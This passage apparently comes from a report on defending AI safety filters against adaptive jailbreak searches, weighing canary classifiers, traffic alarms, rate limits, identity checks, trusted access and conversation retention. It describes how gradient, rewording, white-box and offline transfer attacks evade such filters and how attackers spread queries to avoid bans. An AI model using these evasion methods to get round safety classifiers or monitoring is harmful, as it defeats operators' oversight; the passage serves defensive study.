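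Leong used a gradient-based attack, which exploits a filter's internals, to produce 49 harmful inputs that the main filter scored as safe. Llama Guard, acting as the canary, caught 37 of them (75.5%). With so few inputs, the true rate could be from about 62% to 85%. The best single canary caught 93.9% of the inputs.

Attacks that repeatedly reworded a request got past the fine-tuned filters only 3.3% of the time, so a canary had few successful attacks to catch. But Leong ran these attacks with a reduced budget. Sabolić and colleagues ran the same type of search against a different filter, with up to 9,600 queries per request, and it succeeded 80% of the time.

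A canary works best when attackers don't know about it. An attacker with full access to both classifiers made them both score the input as safe for 11 of 20 prompts. In another test, comparing the two classifiers' scores stopped the attack on 70% of prompts with one pair of classifiers but only 30% with another.

A canary that has stopped working can also look like one that has detected nothing. Leong found that three reasoning models, limited to 16 tokens of output, used up the limit before giving a score. None returned a valid score in 100 attempts, and the software recorded a default score instead.

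Leong also tried an alarm that monitors all traffic for a change in the pattern of scores. It detected 86.8% of changes, after about 40 prompts on average, but the new traffic in these tests was mostly harmful. An attacker who sends 100 requests among a million would barely change the pattern.

### Limits, identity checks and records

Rate limits slow a search without identifying the attacker. At 1,000 queries a day per account, a search of 660,000 queries would take one account almost two years, or 22 accounts one month. At the 1,800 queries a minute that Google allowed on its image service in 2019, one account could finish the same search in about six hours. A limit strict enough to slow an attacker substantially would also obstruct safety researchers who run large tests and companies whose software sends requests all day.

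Identity checks raise c and make it harder to return after a ban. In the earlier example, increasing the price of an account from $5 to $50 would bring the attacker's bill to $165,000. An attacker with stolen identities could still pay much less per account. Honest users would have to hand over personal documents, and people who lack them or need to stay anonymous would lose access.

Trusted access lets an operator keep strict filters for the public while vetted professionals work with fewer restrictions. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic allows users at every access level to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but keeps a wide safety margin around other hacking requests. Researchers who apply for more access must reveal their identity and what they are working on. Independent researchers and students may find it harder to qualify than employees of large institutions. An attacker who steals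 a trusted account faces fewer filters than one who opens a new account.

Switching off filters for a known group can cause problems even without an attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover the contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. According to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), about 50,000 people took part, and the setting that turned off blocking also stopped flags from being recorded. Anthropic still had the conversations, so it could scan them later with Claude Sonnet 5. Staff then reviewed 62 conversations with high-risk flags that weren't part of security testing, and found no misuse that gave an attacker usable help.

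That check was possible only because Anthropic had kept the text. Stored conversations also let an operator trace an attacker's earlier attempts after one succeeds, and Anthropic plans to automate investigations across many users by January 2027. But stored conversations can leak, and staff may read them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* notes that Fable 5 came with required data retention, which may rule it out for researchers who work with confidential data. An operator could store numerical summaries instead, as Chen and colleagues did with pictures. Summaries take less space and expose less, but the operator can't later run a better classifier on the original conversations.

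### Searches the operator never sees

All of these methods need an operator who sees the traffic. If a company publishes a model's weights, attackers can run the model on their own computers, where nobody counts flags, limits queries or keeps records. They can also remove the filter. Identity checks could restrict who downloads the weights, but they stop working once someone passes on a copy.

Attackers can also practise on a copy or a close substitute and send only the finished attack to the real service. In the formula, F then falls close to zero, so bans and rate limits barely hinder the attack. The transfer attack by McKenzie and colleagues sent the target only 40 queries per request, few enough to spread over several accounts. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their detector couldn't detect attacks prepared offline, and that it would fail if the model leaked.

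Identity checks and trusted access still help in that case, because the attacker eventually has to use the real service. Retained conversations can help an operator find the successful request afterwards. A canary that doesn't share the copied filter's weaknesses might catch the request in time.
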